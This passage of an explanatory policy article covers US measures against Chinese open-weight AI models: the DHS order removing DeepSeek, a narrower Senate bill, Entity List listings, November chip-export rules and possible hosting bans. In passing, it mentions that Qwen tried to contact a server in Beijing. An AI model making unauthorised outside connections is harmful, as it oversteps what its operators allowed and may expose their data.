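The DHS order applies only to DeepSeek. An agency could replace a DeepSeek model with Qwen, the model that tried to contact a server in Beijing, and still comply. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that in September American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, of large-scale distillation. DHS doesn't cite that accusation in its order, and distillation wouldn't by itself make a model unsafe to run. But a concern about Chinese control over a model's developer would apply to the other five companies too.

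The order changes little outside government work. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* notes that the order doesn't stop private individuals from downloading or running DeepSeek.

### Bills, blacklists and chips

A bill in the US Senate would also ban DeepSeek from executive agencies, but its definition is narrower. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from either High-Flyer (DeepSeek's parent company) or a company High-Flyer owns. This definition addresses the problem of sending government data to China, but an agency could argue that it doesn't cover weights running on an American company's servers.

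The Commerce Department could also put Chinese developers on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, it had not done so in response to the distillation allegations. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American chips, but Americans can still download its models, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 seventeen months after the listing.

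The Commerce Department's newest rule, of 16 November, concerns the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, suppliers also need permission to sell to data centres that rent out the equivalent of more than about 330 advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies.

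Repeating V3's main training run on 330 H800 chips would take about eleven months at the speed DeepSeek got from each chip. Newer chips are faster, but the limit would still make it difficult to train a leading model on rented machines. It would do little to stop anyone from using a finished model, since about 16 chips are enough to run Kimi K3.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. For the largest models, one such point is hosting. The US government could forbid American cloud companies from offering a particular Chinese model, which would cut off most customers who can't afford the hardware to run it themselves. But the ban would also take the model away from defenders and ordinary businesses, and foreign hosts could still offer it. For a small model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, a hosting ban would achieve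 little, because people can run the model on a good desktop computer.
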